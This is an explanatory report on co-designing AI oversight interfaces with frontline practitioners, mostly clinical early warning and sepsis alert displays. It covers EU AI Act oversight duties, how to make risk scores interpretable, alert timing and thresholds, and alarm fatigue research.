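# Co-designing AI Oversight Interfaces with Clinicians, Operators and Other Frontline Practitioners

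## What is an oversight interface, and what counts as co-designing one?

An oversight interface is the set of displays, alerts and controls through which a person monitors an AI system and intervenes in what it does. On a hospital ward it can be as simple as an early warning score beside a patient's name. Software recalculates the score from the patient's pulse, breathing, blood tests and other data to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate. Suppose a nurse on a night shift sees the score climb, but the patient is asleep and looks no worse than an hour ago. She can call a physician, who will have to leave someone else, or she can wait and look again in twenty minutes. Her choice will depend partly on her training and partly on whether the screen shows why the score rose, how old the underlying measurements are, and what she can do about it from where she stands.

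Co-design, also called participatory design, is design in which the future users help to define the problem and shape the solution. For oversight interfaces, these users are frontline practitioners, the people who do or supervise the work, such as nurses, physicians, plant operators, dispatchers and teachers. They know how the work goes when it is busy, which alarms their colleagues have learned to ignore, and who answers the phone at three in the morning. A designer who has never worked a night shift may not know these things. Whether this knowledge improves interfaces is a separate question from whether better interfaces reduce harm.

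### Monitoring and intervening

Policy documents use the phrase "human oversight" loosely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, defines it more exactly as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The overseer monitors the system's operation and output, and intervenes when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a nurse who happens to notice an odd score becomes an overseer only when the hospital gives her the job of checking scores, trains her for it and lets her act on what she finds.

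Monitoring and intervention can each fail in several ways, which the framework helps distinguish. Monitoring fails when information is missing or late, or when the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it. On the ward, for example, a score might be based on blood results from six hours ago, appear as a small red digit in a list of thirty patients, or use a scale that nobody has explained. Intervention fails when the overseer lacks the authority or skill to act, or when the action is unavailable or has too many drawbacks at that moment. A designer who hears only that "the nurses don't respond to the score" can't tell which of these problems to fix.

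Gaube and colleagues also separate a task layer, the work that the AI system does or assists, from an oversight layer, the work of watching over it. In their example of a head scan, the task layer includes an AI tool that analyses CT images for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding), highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. It also includes the radiologists or emergency clinicians who review the highlighted regions, interpret the images and decide on treatment, within the hospital's protocols and IT systems. The oversight layer is meant to correct diagnostic errors and workflow faults. In this layer, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, the change in a model's performance over time. They use software that records diagnoses for audit and flags possible mistakes, and they work within the time the hospital sets aside for review.

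The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both. A radiologist who reads scans with the tool and overrides a wrong output is both user and overseer. So is the ward nurse, who relies on the score to care for her patient and must also judge whether to believe it. One screen then has to serve two purposes, which can conflict. For example, a hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also correct an AI system's unfairness may find that the second duty interferes with the first.

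Overseers also work on different time scales. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or halts individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist amends an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people review many cases and change the system or the work around it, as when a developer notices that accuracy is slipping and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. Frontline practitioners mostly do real-time oversight, but their reports of strange outputs can inform the other two kinds if the interface lets them file reports quickly.

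### What an overseer needs, and what a screen can supply

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to mitigate risk as an overseer. She needs causal power, meaning she can take some action that changes what the system does or the consequences. She needs epistemic access, which is knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is near and which action would avert it. She needs the self-control to choose that action and carry it through, which exhaustion or boredom can take away. She also needs fitting intentions, so she must want to mitigate the risk. Each condition is a matter of degree. For causal power, a worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a tool for ranking university applicants may need only the power to disregard its ranking and report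 the fault.

On this account, a person who has power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. The more important point on a ward is that if the hospital makes a nurse answerable for the score but gives her no means to act on her doubts, it has added someone to blame without reducing the risk.

Sterz and colleagues connect technical design to only two of the conditions, causal power and epistemic access. Controls that let the overseer stop, override or undo an output add to her causal power. Explanations, readable inputs and outputs, and a filter that picks out the cases most in need of review add to her epistemic access. A system whose speed or display she can adjust may help with both. They look to training, motivation and job design for the other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions.

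That boundary is probably too strict. Sterz and colleagues discuss showing the AI's output only after the overseer has formed her own view, so that it does not sway her, and they class this under the working environment. In practice, the screen withholds the output. They also describe a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and whose mind wanders because so little happens, a problem that the display can surely worsen or ease. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held co-design workshops with people checking an AI grader. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, they go further and argue that the interface shapes what the work feels like over long periods, so it should support engagement, meaning and a sense of agency as well as accuracy. They base this on participants' accounts and theories of work design, which are weaker evidence than a count of errors caught.

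Power and knowledge also appear to be linked in people's experience. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These perceptions do not show that a real choice makes people better at preventing crashes, but they give designers some reason to doubt that a panel of explanations can make up for a missing control.

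An interface cannot give its users power that the organisation withholds. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or raising an objection where nobody will consider it. If the physicians on a ward habitually ignore calls based on the score alone, a better call button does not help the nurse, who knows this although the software designer probably does not.

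### From being studied to deciding

Gaube and colleagues found the same gap in knowledge when they turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They found that detailed answers required people who work directly with the AI system as well as technical and governance specialists. In the hiring case, the exercise revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other, the sort of fault that a description of the software alone would miss. Because Gaube and colleagues were testing their own template, the trial provides little evidence of how well the method works when others use it.

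Practitioners can take part to very different degrees. At the low end, designers study them. They shadow a nurse, time her rounds and read the log of alerts she dismissed. She supplies data and may never see the result. In consultation, designers ask what she thinks of a draft or watch her use it, then decide among themselves what to change. In joint design, she works with them while the problem is still being defined, sketching screens and arguing with the data scientist about what the alert is for. At the high end, practitioners make decisions through a vote or a veto, which may extend to refusing the AI's score altogether.

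In user-centred design, designers study users, consult them and test designs with them, but keep the decisions. Co-design starts with practitioners and designers working on the design together, and practitioners may also make the decisions. The difference matters when the designers have misunderstood the problem. Suppose a team believes nurses overlook the score, so it tests three brighter versions and adopts the brightest because nurses find it fastest. Nurses who had helped to define the problem might have said that they see the score but cannot get anyone to come. Some teams describe two feedback sessions on a finished screen as co-design, so a project's label does not reliably show which approach it used.

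Co-design has its roots in disputes over power in Scandinavian workplaces of the 1970s. Employers were installing computers to plan and control production, and unions wanted a say. In Norway, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard so that its members could study the systems coming into their plants and bargain over them. The agreements that followed gave workers a right to information about new computer systems and some influence over their introduction. Researchers and unions in Sweden and Denmark ran similar projects. Unions could still object to a system more easily than they could propose a different one. The UTOPIA project, which started in 1981 with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, tried to change that. Typographers and researchers designed computer tools for newspaper page layout together, using mock-ups made of paper, cardboard and plywood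 so that the typographers could act out their skilled work before anyone had written the software. Paper prototypes are still common in co-design workshops, but union bargaining over the systems is much rarer.

### What European law requires

The best-known legal duty in this area is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns "high-risk" systems. Providers, the organisations that develop such systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the Article counts suitable human-machine interface tools among the means. As appropriate to the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

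- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the pull towards over-reliance, which means accepting an output that she should have rejected;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

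Sterz and colleagues point out that most of this list corresponds to causal power and epistemic access, with some bearing on self-control and almost none on intentions. They also criticise the list as uneven, because its items range from a stop button, which is specific, to "understanding", which could mean almost anything. The list also leaves out the system's inputs, which matter on a ward because a nurse who cannot see that a sensor has slipped off will misjudge a score that the software has calculated correctly.

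These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, sets two starting dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, these include AI in education, employment and critical infrastructure, and the earlier date was 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, including medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. A ward score that counts as a medical device would normally fall in this second group. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amending regulation gives delays to technical standards as one reason for easing the burden on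 companies. These standards are supposed to turn phrases like "correctly interpret" into requirements that a designer can build to and an inspector can check.

The European Union's AI Act does not oblige anyone to involve users in design. Article 95 mentions stakeholder participation in the design of AI systems only as a subject for voluntary codes of conduct. The binding duties concern the finished system and the people who run it. Under Article 26, deployers, such as a hospital that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a risk. The Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but not to consult them. The provider, which is responsible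 for the interface, can therefore meet its design duties without speaking to a nurse, as long as nurses can effectively oversee the finished system.

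## How can practitioners make an AI's output easier to interpret?

Before a ward nurse can act on an early warning score of 0.72, she has to work out what the number means for her patient and whether to believe it. Interpretability here means her ability to do both. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for insight into a model's internals, such as which inputs carried the most weight in a calculation. That insight may or may not help at the bedside. A data scientist who knows every weight in the model may have no idea whether this patient needs a physician. The nurse may be able to tell that the score is wrong by looking at the patient, even if she knows nothing about the model.

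Clinicians vary in how much they want to know about how an AI system works. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, interviewed 15 physicians and nurses about mock-up screens that showed deterioration scores for hospital patients, and revised the screens after seven interviews. Some participants cared little how the software calculated the score, and one wanted to study the calculation in quiet moments, not while deciding whom to see first. Participants were more interested when knowing what drove the score could affect care. One clinician remarked that the team can't change a patient's age if age makes up 95% of the score, but can treat blood pressure if that is the cause.

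A score shown without explanation is also easy to ignore. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features* (2024), twelve clinicians talked through simulated records of patients with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They initially reasoned from the clinical data and did not mention the deterioration score in the records. After interviewers asked about the score, the clinicians discussed it in later cases, but they were still unsure how to interpret or apply it and wanted to know how its developers had derived and validated it.

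### Giving the number a meaning

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability but may not be one, so a nurse who reads 0.72 as "72% likely" could be badly wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 past patients who scored about 0.72 deteriorated within twelve hours. The interface should then show her "20% risk in the next 12 hours". If the usual figure on her ward is 4%, her patient's risk is five times the norm, but four out of five such patients will not deteriorate in that time.

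Developers are responsible for calibration, which means matching scores to observed frequencies. Practitioners can insist that the screen state what event the score predicts, over what period, and the usual risk, so that a nurse can judge how worried to be compared with an ordinary patient on the unit. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020), Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser developed a display with some of this information through design sessions with critical care nurses and physicians. The final version, for a model that predicts the risk of death in children's intensive care, shows the predicted risk beside a baseline risk, both as percentages.

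Even experienced clinicians struggle without such anchors. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the Epic Sepsis Module, an alerting tool built into a widely used hospital record system. Participants could not understand why an obvious case of sepsis sometimes scored lower than a doubtful one. One physician complained that the score followed none of the diagnostic criteria he knew and could "go really high", so he did not know where the scale ended.

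### Trends in place of single values

In an intensive care unit (ICU), a high risk score does little to distinguish one patient from another, because everyone there is at high risk. Clinicians made this point to Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025), who were designing a display for software that estimates how ill a patient is and how likely she is to develop delirium, an acute disturbance of attention and awareness. The software combines medical records with data from wearable sensors, cameras and room sensors. *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System* reports that ten ICU clinicians commented on images of an early version in eight co-design sessions, seven of them individual interviews. They asked the designers to emphasise changes in the score and the factors behind those changes, and to define "low" and "high" risk clearly. Only one of the ten was a nurse,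 and several were already interested or involved in AI research, so the group may have been unusually receptive.

Butler and colleagues heard much the same from clinicians who work across the hospital. One physician would probably pass over a patient whose score was high but falling and look at those who were getting worse. A nurse pointed out that long-standing illness inflates some patients' scores, so a single reading does not show whether anything is new. The clinicians disagreed about how far back the trend should go. One physician suggested about 72 hours for an ICU and eight for an emergency department, where most patients have just arrived.

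The nurse now sees a line on the redesigned ward screen that rises from 6% at 10 p.m. to 11% at midnight and 20% at 2 a.m., so she can tell that her patient is getting worse and roughly how fast. If the line had fallen from 35% to 20% after treatment, the latest number would have been the same, but she would have made a quite different decision.

SepsisLab, a prototype by Zhang and colleagues, draws the past risk as a solid line and the forecast for the next four hours as a dashed one. The different line styles matter because the forecast is also a model output, and a hurried reader could mistake it for something that has happened. The solid line needs careful reading too, because a risk estimate can jump when a laboratory result arrives, although the patient's condition changed hours earlier.

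### Vital signs and treatments beside the score

*Engaging Multidisciplinary Clinical Users in the Design* (Helman, Terry and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed record of design changes. The researchers were developing a display for a model that forecasts heart and breathing instability in ICU patients. They held two rounds of online focus groups with 23 clinicians, 11 of them nurses and the rest physicians, nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each round had one group of nurses, one of clinicians who can prescribe, and one that combined the two, so the researchers could check whether people spoke differently in mixed company.

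The first version had the risk forecast on the right and coloured ribbons on the left for "fluid responsiveness", "arterial tone" and "cardiac performance". Recommended actions ran along the bottom. After the first round, the researchers moved the vital-sign trends to the left, where people start reading, labelled the axes and removed check marks that cluttered the screen. They also added the fluids and medicines the patient had received, with details that appear when the user points at them. Participants particularly liked seeing treatments next to vital signs. A physician expected this to save the tedium of looking up vital signs and then switching to the medication record for treatments.

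Related information can also change what a reading means. A physician told Butler and colleagues about a patient whom an emergency department had discharged by mistake. The patient's oxygen reading was 100%, but the physician in charge did not know that the patient was receiving extra oxygen, and the screen did not show it. The department later added the oxygen supply to its display. Another participant described a patient whose haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in the blood, had fallen from nine to six overnight. The patient's heart rate was 84, which would usually be normal but should have been much higher after that much blood loss.

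The ward nurse's screen therefore gets two more lines under the risk trend. The patient's oxygen level has stayed at 95% all night, but staff have raised her oxygen supply from two litres a minute to six, and her breathing rate has climbed from 18 to 26 breaths a minute. The nurse can now check whether the score fits the patient's condition and the treatment she has already received. In this case it does, and the patient had looked stable only because the extra oxygen was keeping her level steady.

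### The age of the data

Helman and colleagues' participants also asked for a "last updated" time. On a ward, this can mean either when the software last calculated the score or when someone last took each measurement. A score calculated at 1:58 may rest partly on a blood test from six the previous evening. Showing only the calculation time may give the nurse false confidence.

Butler and colleagues found support for greying out laboratory results once they are more than 18 or 24 hours old. They also tried "comet graphs", in which colour and a tail of varying length showed the age and spread of the readings. These showed more information, but participants did not favour them, and one preferred the plainer graphs because the comets were unfamiliar. In Davidson and colleagues' sessions, clinicians asked for the times of events such as pain, movement and noise, so they could see what else had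 been happening.

Old data can still be useful, and it is not obvious who should decide when they are out of date. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026) tested mock-ups of software that recommends ventilator settings. One version listed every input with its value and time, and marked outdated entries in yellow. The four physicians chose this version but objected that they, not the software, should judge whether a value was out of date. The four nurses chose the shortest version, which showed only whether each input was available.

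For the patient with the 20% risk, the interface now shows an eight-hour-old lactate result in grey, with its time beside it. Lactate in the blood often rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The nurse can see how much of the score reflects her patient's current condition and has a reason to ask for a new test.

### Evidence beside the AI's verdict

Clinicians want to check the patient's data themselves before they act on an alert. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, they complained that they had to leave the alert window to do so. A physician in Helman and colleagues' study liked having heart rate and blood pressure on the same screen as the forecast, because clinicians could use their own skills to check the AI when it seemed "a little bit off". Teachers asked for something similar in Lumilo, a display for monitoring pupils who work with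 AI tutoring software. It shows raw examples of the pupils' work alongside the AI's judgement.

The evidence behind an AI's output needs to be where practitioners will see it. The Epic module listed how much each factor had contributed to the sepsis score, but only one of the six clinicians whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed knew about the list, and the others had never clicked that far. Barda and colleagues put this kind of information on the main display, grouped related measurements together and described trends in words, for example that creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had risen since its lowest value.

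Suppose the ward screen lists breathing rate and oxygen supply as the main reasons for the rise in a patient's score and lets the nurse open the underlying readings. This helps her judge whether the score is right, which a longer explanation of the model would not do. She now knows what to check first, so she counts the patient's breaths for a minute. If she counts 26, she has good reason to take the score seriously. If she counts 16 and finds a loose electrode on the patient's chest, she can discount the score and fix the electrode.

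Jung's mock-up included a warning for highly unusual input values. The physicians wanted to rename it from "outlier warning" to "input warning" because clinicians might mistake an outlier for an abnormal finding in the patient. The nurses wanted to see the exact value that triggered the warning and be able to correct it if it was wrong. When there was no warning, the physicians wanted a line of text saying so, presumably to show that the check had run, while the nurses preferred an empty space.

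SepsisLab also helps clinicians decide what to find out next, which a list of reasons does not. A grey band around the risk line shows how uncertain the forecast is. The software ranks up to five missing laboratory tests by how much each would narrow the band, and a clinician can select a test to preview its likely effect on the forecast before ordering it. Six clinicians who tried the prototype were enthusiastic. Zhang and colleagues justify this kind of band by citing earlier research in which such intervals evoked high levels of trust. They acknowledge that other ways of drawing uncertainty have produced more accurate judgements of risk, but argue that clinicians need only a sense of relative risk here. Because an overseer's job includes rejecting wrong outputs, accuracy seems a better aim than trust.

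### Formats that match existing reasoning

Experienced clinicians read a familiar screen quickly because they have learned what its colours and positions mean. If a new display marks values differently from the hospital's record system, they have to switch between two sets of conventions, which they won't do in a stressful moment. A physician's warning about this problem gave Butler and colleagues' paper its title. Vocabulary causes similar trouble. A physician in Helman and colleagues' groups understood "arterial tone" but would never use the phrase on a ward round. The same physician could not tell whether a red line on the graph was a target. Another noted that the researchers had needed about five minutes to explain the screen.

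An AI's output can also match the order in which practitioners think. The clinicians in Zhang and colleagues' study said that to diagnose sepsis, they form a few hypotheses, order tests, revise the hypotheses and then decide whether to treat, test again or wait. The Epic module addressed only the final decision. Participants felt that it was competing with them, and all six ignored it. They would have preferred an early prompt to consider sepsis, or advice on which test to order.

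Clinicians disagreed about whether an AI should recommend treatments. Some participants in Davidson and colleagues' study wanted recommendations, while others, especially the more experienced, preferred to see the main risk factors and draw up their own plans. Several participants in Helman and colleagues' study thought the "Actions" panel intruded on their judgement. They also said, without being asked, that relatives at the bedside would read the recommendations and might lose trust in a nurse who had good reasons for not following them. The revised design lets staff hide the panel.

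Nurses and physicians may need different amounts of detail from the same system. Jung put a certainty rating and the input warning on the main screen and fuller explanations on a second screen, one click away. The physicians found the second screen useful, but the nurses thought it too detailed and would have been content with the first. For the nurses in Helman and colleagues' groups, a compact display was also useful for conveying a complicated picture to a physician who wants only the highlights.

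The last change to the ward screen adds a line above the graphs, in ordinary ward language, that reads "Breathing faster and needing more oxygen since midnight." The nurse can use it to decide what to say when she calls the physician. A physician who would dismiss "her score is 0.72" may well come if told that the patient's breathing rate is 26 and her oxygen supply has been tripled.

However, Butler and colleagues note that a display built around existing habits may give up some of the technology's potential to change them. If a ward habitually overlooks slow declines in breathing, a screen that looks just like the old one may help that habit persist.

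### From preference to comprehension

Nearly all of this evidence consists of what clinicians said about mock-ups. Helman and colleagues showed participants a static picture, which none of them used to care for a patient. The interviews are good evidence of what clinicians want and what confuses them, but they do not show that anyone judges patients better with the revised screens. People sometimes prefer a display that misleads them. One of Butler and colleagues' participants suspected that most colleagues' design opinions were based on feeling, and would have liked data from systematic tests. Such data are scarce even for systems in use. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, compared how hospital groups presented their predictions, from pop-up alerts to separate dashboards, and found that none had reported which method led to more appropriate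 actions and better outcomes.

Jung's study is a rare one that checked whether practitioners understood the explanations. Physicians and nurses, in separate groups, answered questions about the explanation screens, such as which inputs were missing and which one had an importance of 80% for the recommendation. Both groups answered correctly, but each gave a joint answer, so one person who understood could have answered for the other three. All the physicians had also worked on earlier stages of the design. The questions were easier than an overseer's task of telling sound recommendations from unsound ones. The nurses read the importance chart without difficulty but doubted that they would use it in daily work.

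The physicians in that study objected most strongly to an explanation they found easy to understand, which expressed the recommendation as a simple if-then rule that approximated the model's calculation. They asked Jung to drop it because they feared that colleagues would mistakenly believe they understood the model, or would learn medical rules that nobody had validated. A mock-up that readers rate as clear can therefore still mislead them.

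Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, came closer to measuring how a display affects judgement. They asked 25 physicians training in intensive care to think aloud while deciding how to treat four difficult sepsis cases drawn from real records. Each physician had AI support in three cases, with a different display each time, and none in the other. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, though not all recommended them. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays considered diuretics, and nine of those twelve chose to give them. One of the six physicians without AI support considered them.

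The figures suggest that naming an option on a screen can steer a decision even when the software offers no advice. However, the comparison group had only six people, and the figures do not show whether diuretics were the right choice for Richard. Designers who add "repeat lactate" or "call physician" to the ward nurse's display should treat the wording as an intervention and test it both on cases where the score is right and on cases where it is wrong.

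## How can practitioners help make warnings timely?

A nurse may understand a warning but be unable to use it because it came too late. Staff respond to a change in a patient's condition only after six stages, each of which takes time. Someone measures and records the change (data entry), software recalculates the risk (scoring), and an alert reaches a screen or phone (delivery). A person must then see the alert (noticing), decide what it means for this patient (interpreting) and act on it (acting). Data scientists work mainly on scoring, which may be one of the shortest stages.

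### Where the time goes

In an illustrative timeline, the ward patient whose risk reached 20% at 2 a.m. starts breathing markedly faster at 1:15. A nursing assistant counts her breaths at 1:30, writes the number on paper and types it in at 1:55, after finishing the round. The software runs every fifteen minutes, so the new score appears at 2:00. The nurse is busy with someone else and sees the alert at 2:20. She checks the patient and phones the physician, who arrives from another ward at 3:00.

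| Stage | Time taken | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 40 minutes | Recording at the bedside, more frequent checks for patients at risk |
| Scoring | 5 minutes | Software that recalculates with every new entry |
| Delivery | Seconds | A faster network |
| Noticing | 20 minutes | An alert on a device that the nurse carries |
| Interpreting | 10 minutes | Trends and vital signs beside the score |
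| Acting | 30 minutes | An agreement about who comes, and who covers for them |

Lead time is the time between an alert and the event it warns of. An alert is useful only if its lead time is longer than the stages that follow it, which take an hour in this example, and leaves enough time for treatment to work. If the patient collapses at 2:45, the 2:00 alert was correct, but the physician was still on another ward. If the patient would otherwise collapse at 5:00, the stages are finished by 3:00 and the team has two hours to treat her.

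A better model can recognise danger from earlier or subtler signs, which lengthens the lead time and can make up for delays elsewhere, but no model can use a breathing rate that exists only on paper. To shorten the other stages, designers need to know when the assistants do their rounds, which physician covers two wards at night and whether nurses can hear a phone through an isolation-room door. In this timetable, typing in the breathing rate at the bedside would save 25 minutes, five times as much as instant scoring. How often nurses check and chart a patient can also serve as data, as it does in the early warning score tested in the CONCERN trial.

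### Who receives the alert

Who receives an alert affects every stage after scoring. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with six bedside nurses and nine clinicians who order antibiotics, all from one US health system. Interviewers presented two invented cases of possible sepsis and asked what they would want from a future alert. Some nurses wanted the alert to go to the person who places the orders. One explained that on night shifts this clinician comes to see a patient only if the nurse has raised a concern.

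Sending an alert directly to the ordering clinician would save a step, but the clinician would be away from the bedside and would probably have to phone the nurse to check it. If the nurse and clinician both receive it, each may assume that the other is dealing with it, a risk that Gaube and colleagues also found with two overseers in hiring. The design team therefore has to decide who acts first, and the answer may differ between day and night. One of the prescribing clinicians suggested sending the alert to surgeons and other specialists who seldom see sepsis. They might gain a good deal from it, while staff who treat infections all the time would gain little.

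An earlier sepsis alert at the same hospital came with a required response, which shortened the acting stage. According to one nurse, she had to notify the charge nurse, and someone from the medical team had to come to the bedside at once and agree on a plan. She thought nurses had kept up the habit of calling after the hospital withdrew the alert. But earlier research there had found the medical teams lukewarm because the compulsory meetings interrupted their other work.

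Participants also disliked "hard stops", alerts that block the screen until the user responds. One admitted to dismissing a sepsis prompt many times "just to get it off the screen". Participants preferred a notice they could open when convenient. This avoids interruptions, but the notice can sit unread, so users may notice the problem later. One nurse proposed a compromise in which the prompt appears once, the user enters a reason such as "provider notified", and the prompt doesn't reappear for a while.

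The participants all had less than ten years' experience on hospital wards and were discussing a hypothetical alert. Their accounts of who visits whom at night are probably more reliable than their predictions of which alert they would answer.

### Choosing the threshold

Someone also has to set the threshold, the score at which the software raises an alert. Lowering it raises sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients who trigger an alert, but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of other patients who do. A third measure, positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct.

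In this hypothetical example, 4 of 200 patients deteriorate. With a low threshold, the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. On average it gives 3.2 true alerts (80% of 4) and 19.6 false ones (10% of the other 196), so about 14% of its 23 alerts are true. A higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 60% and the false-positive rate to 3%, which leaves about 8 alerts, 29% of them true. Suppose that staff act on half of the alerts at the low threshold and 90% at the higher one.

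| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| False alerts | 19.6 | 5.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% |
| Share of alerts that staff act on (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Deteriorating patients helped | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| False alerts that staff act on | 9.8 | 5.3 |

The higher threshold helps more patients and wastes fewer visits, but this result depends on the assumed response rates. If staff acted on only 60% of the alerts at the higher threshold, they would help 1.4 patients, and the lower threshold would be better. At about 67%, the two thresholds would help the same number of patients.

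Developers can use old patient records to estimate sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but not how often staff will respond to a new alert. Nurses can say how many extra checks they have time for on a night shift, and whether their colleagues still open the alerts from the last system. These answers are guesses, and people may overestimate their own diligence, so a hospital should compare them with the alert logs once the system is running. It should also find out whether staff can tell true alerts from false ones, because the calculation assumes that they respond to both equally often, and experienced nurses may do better.

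Raising the threshold also delays alerts, which the table doesn't show. For the ward patient, a threshold of 10% would have triggered an alert around midnight, two hours earlier than a threshold of 20%. Whether those two hours matter depends on the ward. If the evening physician goes off duty at one o'clock and the night physician covers three wards, an alert at midnight could be worth several more false alarms.

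Practitioners can sometimes identify a cause of false alerts. A nurse in the sepsis interviews complained about alerts triggered by small changes in heart rate, and described a patient whose rate reaches 120 because he is getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks. Software that waited for the rate to stay high for several minutes would probably ignore most such episodes, but it would also alert staff several minutes later when the cause is an infection.

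### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond to alarms slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. Most of the evidence comes from bedside monitors in intensive care, which sound when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a set limit. Most of these alarms don't involve AI, but any AI alert on the unit has to compete with them for staff attention. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cite estimates that 72% to 99% of monitor alarms require no action. They attribute the fatigue to technological, organisational and human factors, so reducing the number of alarms may not be enough to solve the problem.

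*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot in a 20-bed transplant and cardiac unit that supports this view. Three expert nurses and a representative of the monitors' manufacturer drafted new default settings, which the unit's physicians, managers and bedside nurses then reviewed and approved. The group switched off duplicate alarms and had the monitors average oxygen readings over ten seconds, so that a momentary dip would not set off an alarm. They also made moderate alarms quieter and urgent ones louder. Nurse educators trained every nurse individually on the monitors. Process plants hold comparable reviews of their alarms with operators.

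In the ten weeks after the change, the monitors recorded 49,319 alarms, 24% fewer than in the ten weeks before. The unit was also busier, so the rate per patient fell further, from 88 to 59 alarms a day. Yet the nurses' attitudes hardly changed. Of the 24 who completed both surveys, no more than six shifted their view on any item, and half still wanted more training. One likely reason is that there was still an alarm about every 24 minutes for each patient. Alarms for low oxygen did not fall. Nurses also complained about problems that new settings could not fix, such as working out which device was sounding and caring for patients in rooms far apart. The unit had moved to a new building with new monitors and phones a few months earlier, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the settings.

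Default alarm limits apply to every patient, but a heart rate that is worrying in one may be normal for another. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested software that prompts nurses to adjust the limits for individual patients. On a 56-bed medical intensive care unit, the prompt appeared when a nurse silenced an alarm at the bedside if staff had silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour, or if the patient had been outside the limit for more than a fifth of that time. The nurse could change the limit immediately or close the prompt.

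Ruppel and colleagues compared two months before the installation with two months after. The alarms the software targeted fell by only 4.7% overall, with larger drops for heart rate (9.3%), breathing rate (11.8%) and arterial pressure (15.9%), and almost no change for oxygen. The nurses' answers improved more. The share who had recently seen a patient need urgent attention while nobody responded to the alarm fell from 44% to 25%. But about half felt overwhelmed by alarms both before and after.

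The software probably did not cause these changes, because 70% of the nurses who answered said they rarely or never saw the prompt. The second period fell in winter, when the patients were sicker, and Ruppel and colleagues suggest that sicker patients may move less and so set off fewer false alarms. They did not measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms or whether nurses changed any limits. The researchers had used alarm records to choose the trigger for the prompt. Nurses might have told them that the prompt would seldom appear, or that nurses were already adjusting the limits.

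Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms. They placed a laminated card with a checklist for managing alarms under each monitor in one intensive care unit in Istanbul, and charge nurses occasionally reminded staff to use it. Three other units carried on as usual. After 15 days, the average response time in the unit with the cards had fallen from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium-priority ones and from 13 to 10 for urgent ones. Scores on a fatigue questionnaire also improved. Response times in the other units stayed the same.

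These results call for caution. Only one unit used the card, and the researchers chose the units rather than assigning them at random. Several averages in the comparison group are identical before and after, to the last decimal place, which is surprising for two separate 24-hour observations. The gains of three to eight seconds are also small compared with the half-hour a ward may wait for a physician. Nurses may also respond faster without understanding the alarm better. Even with the card, they correctly identified only 18% of urgent alarms.

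Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies and found that researchers had rarely measured what happened to patients. In one study, nurses who tailored alarm limits to their patients had more alarms than before. This may have been an improvement if the extra alarms were relevant, but counting alarms cannot show whether they were.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

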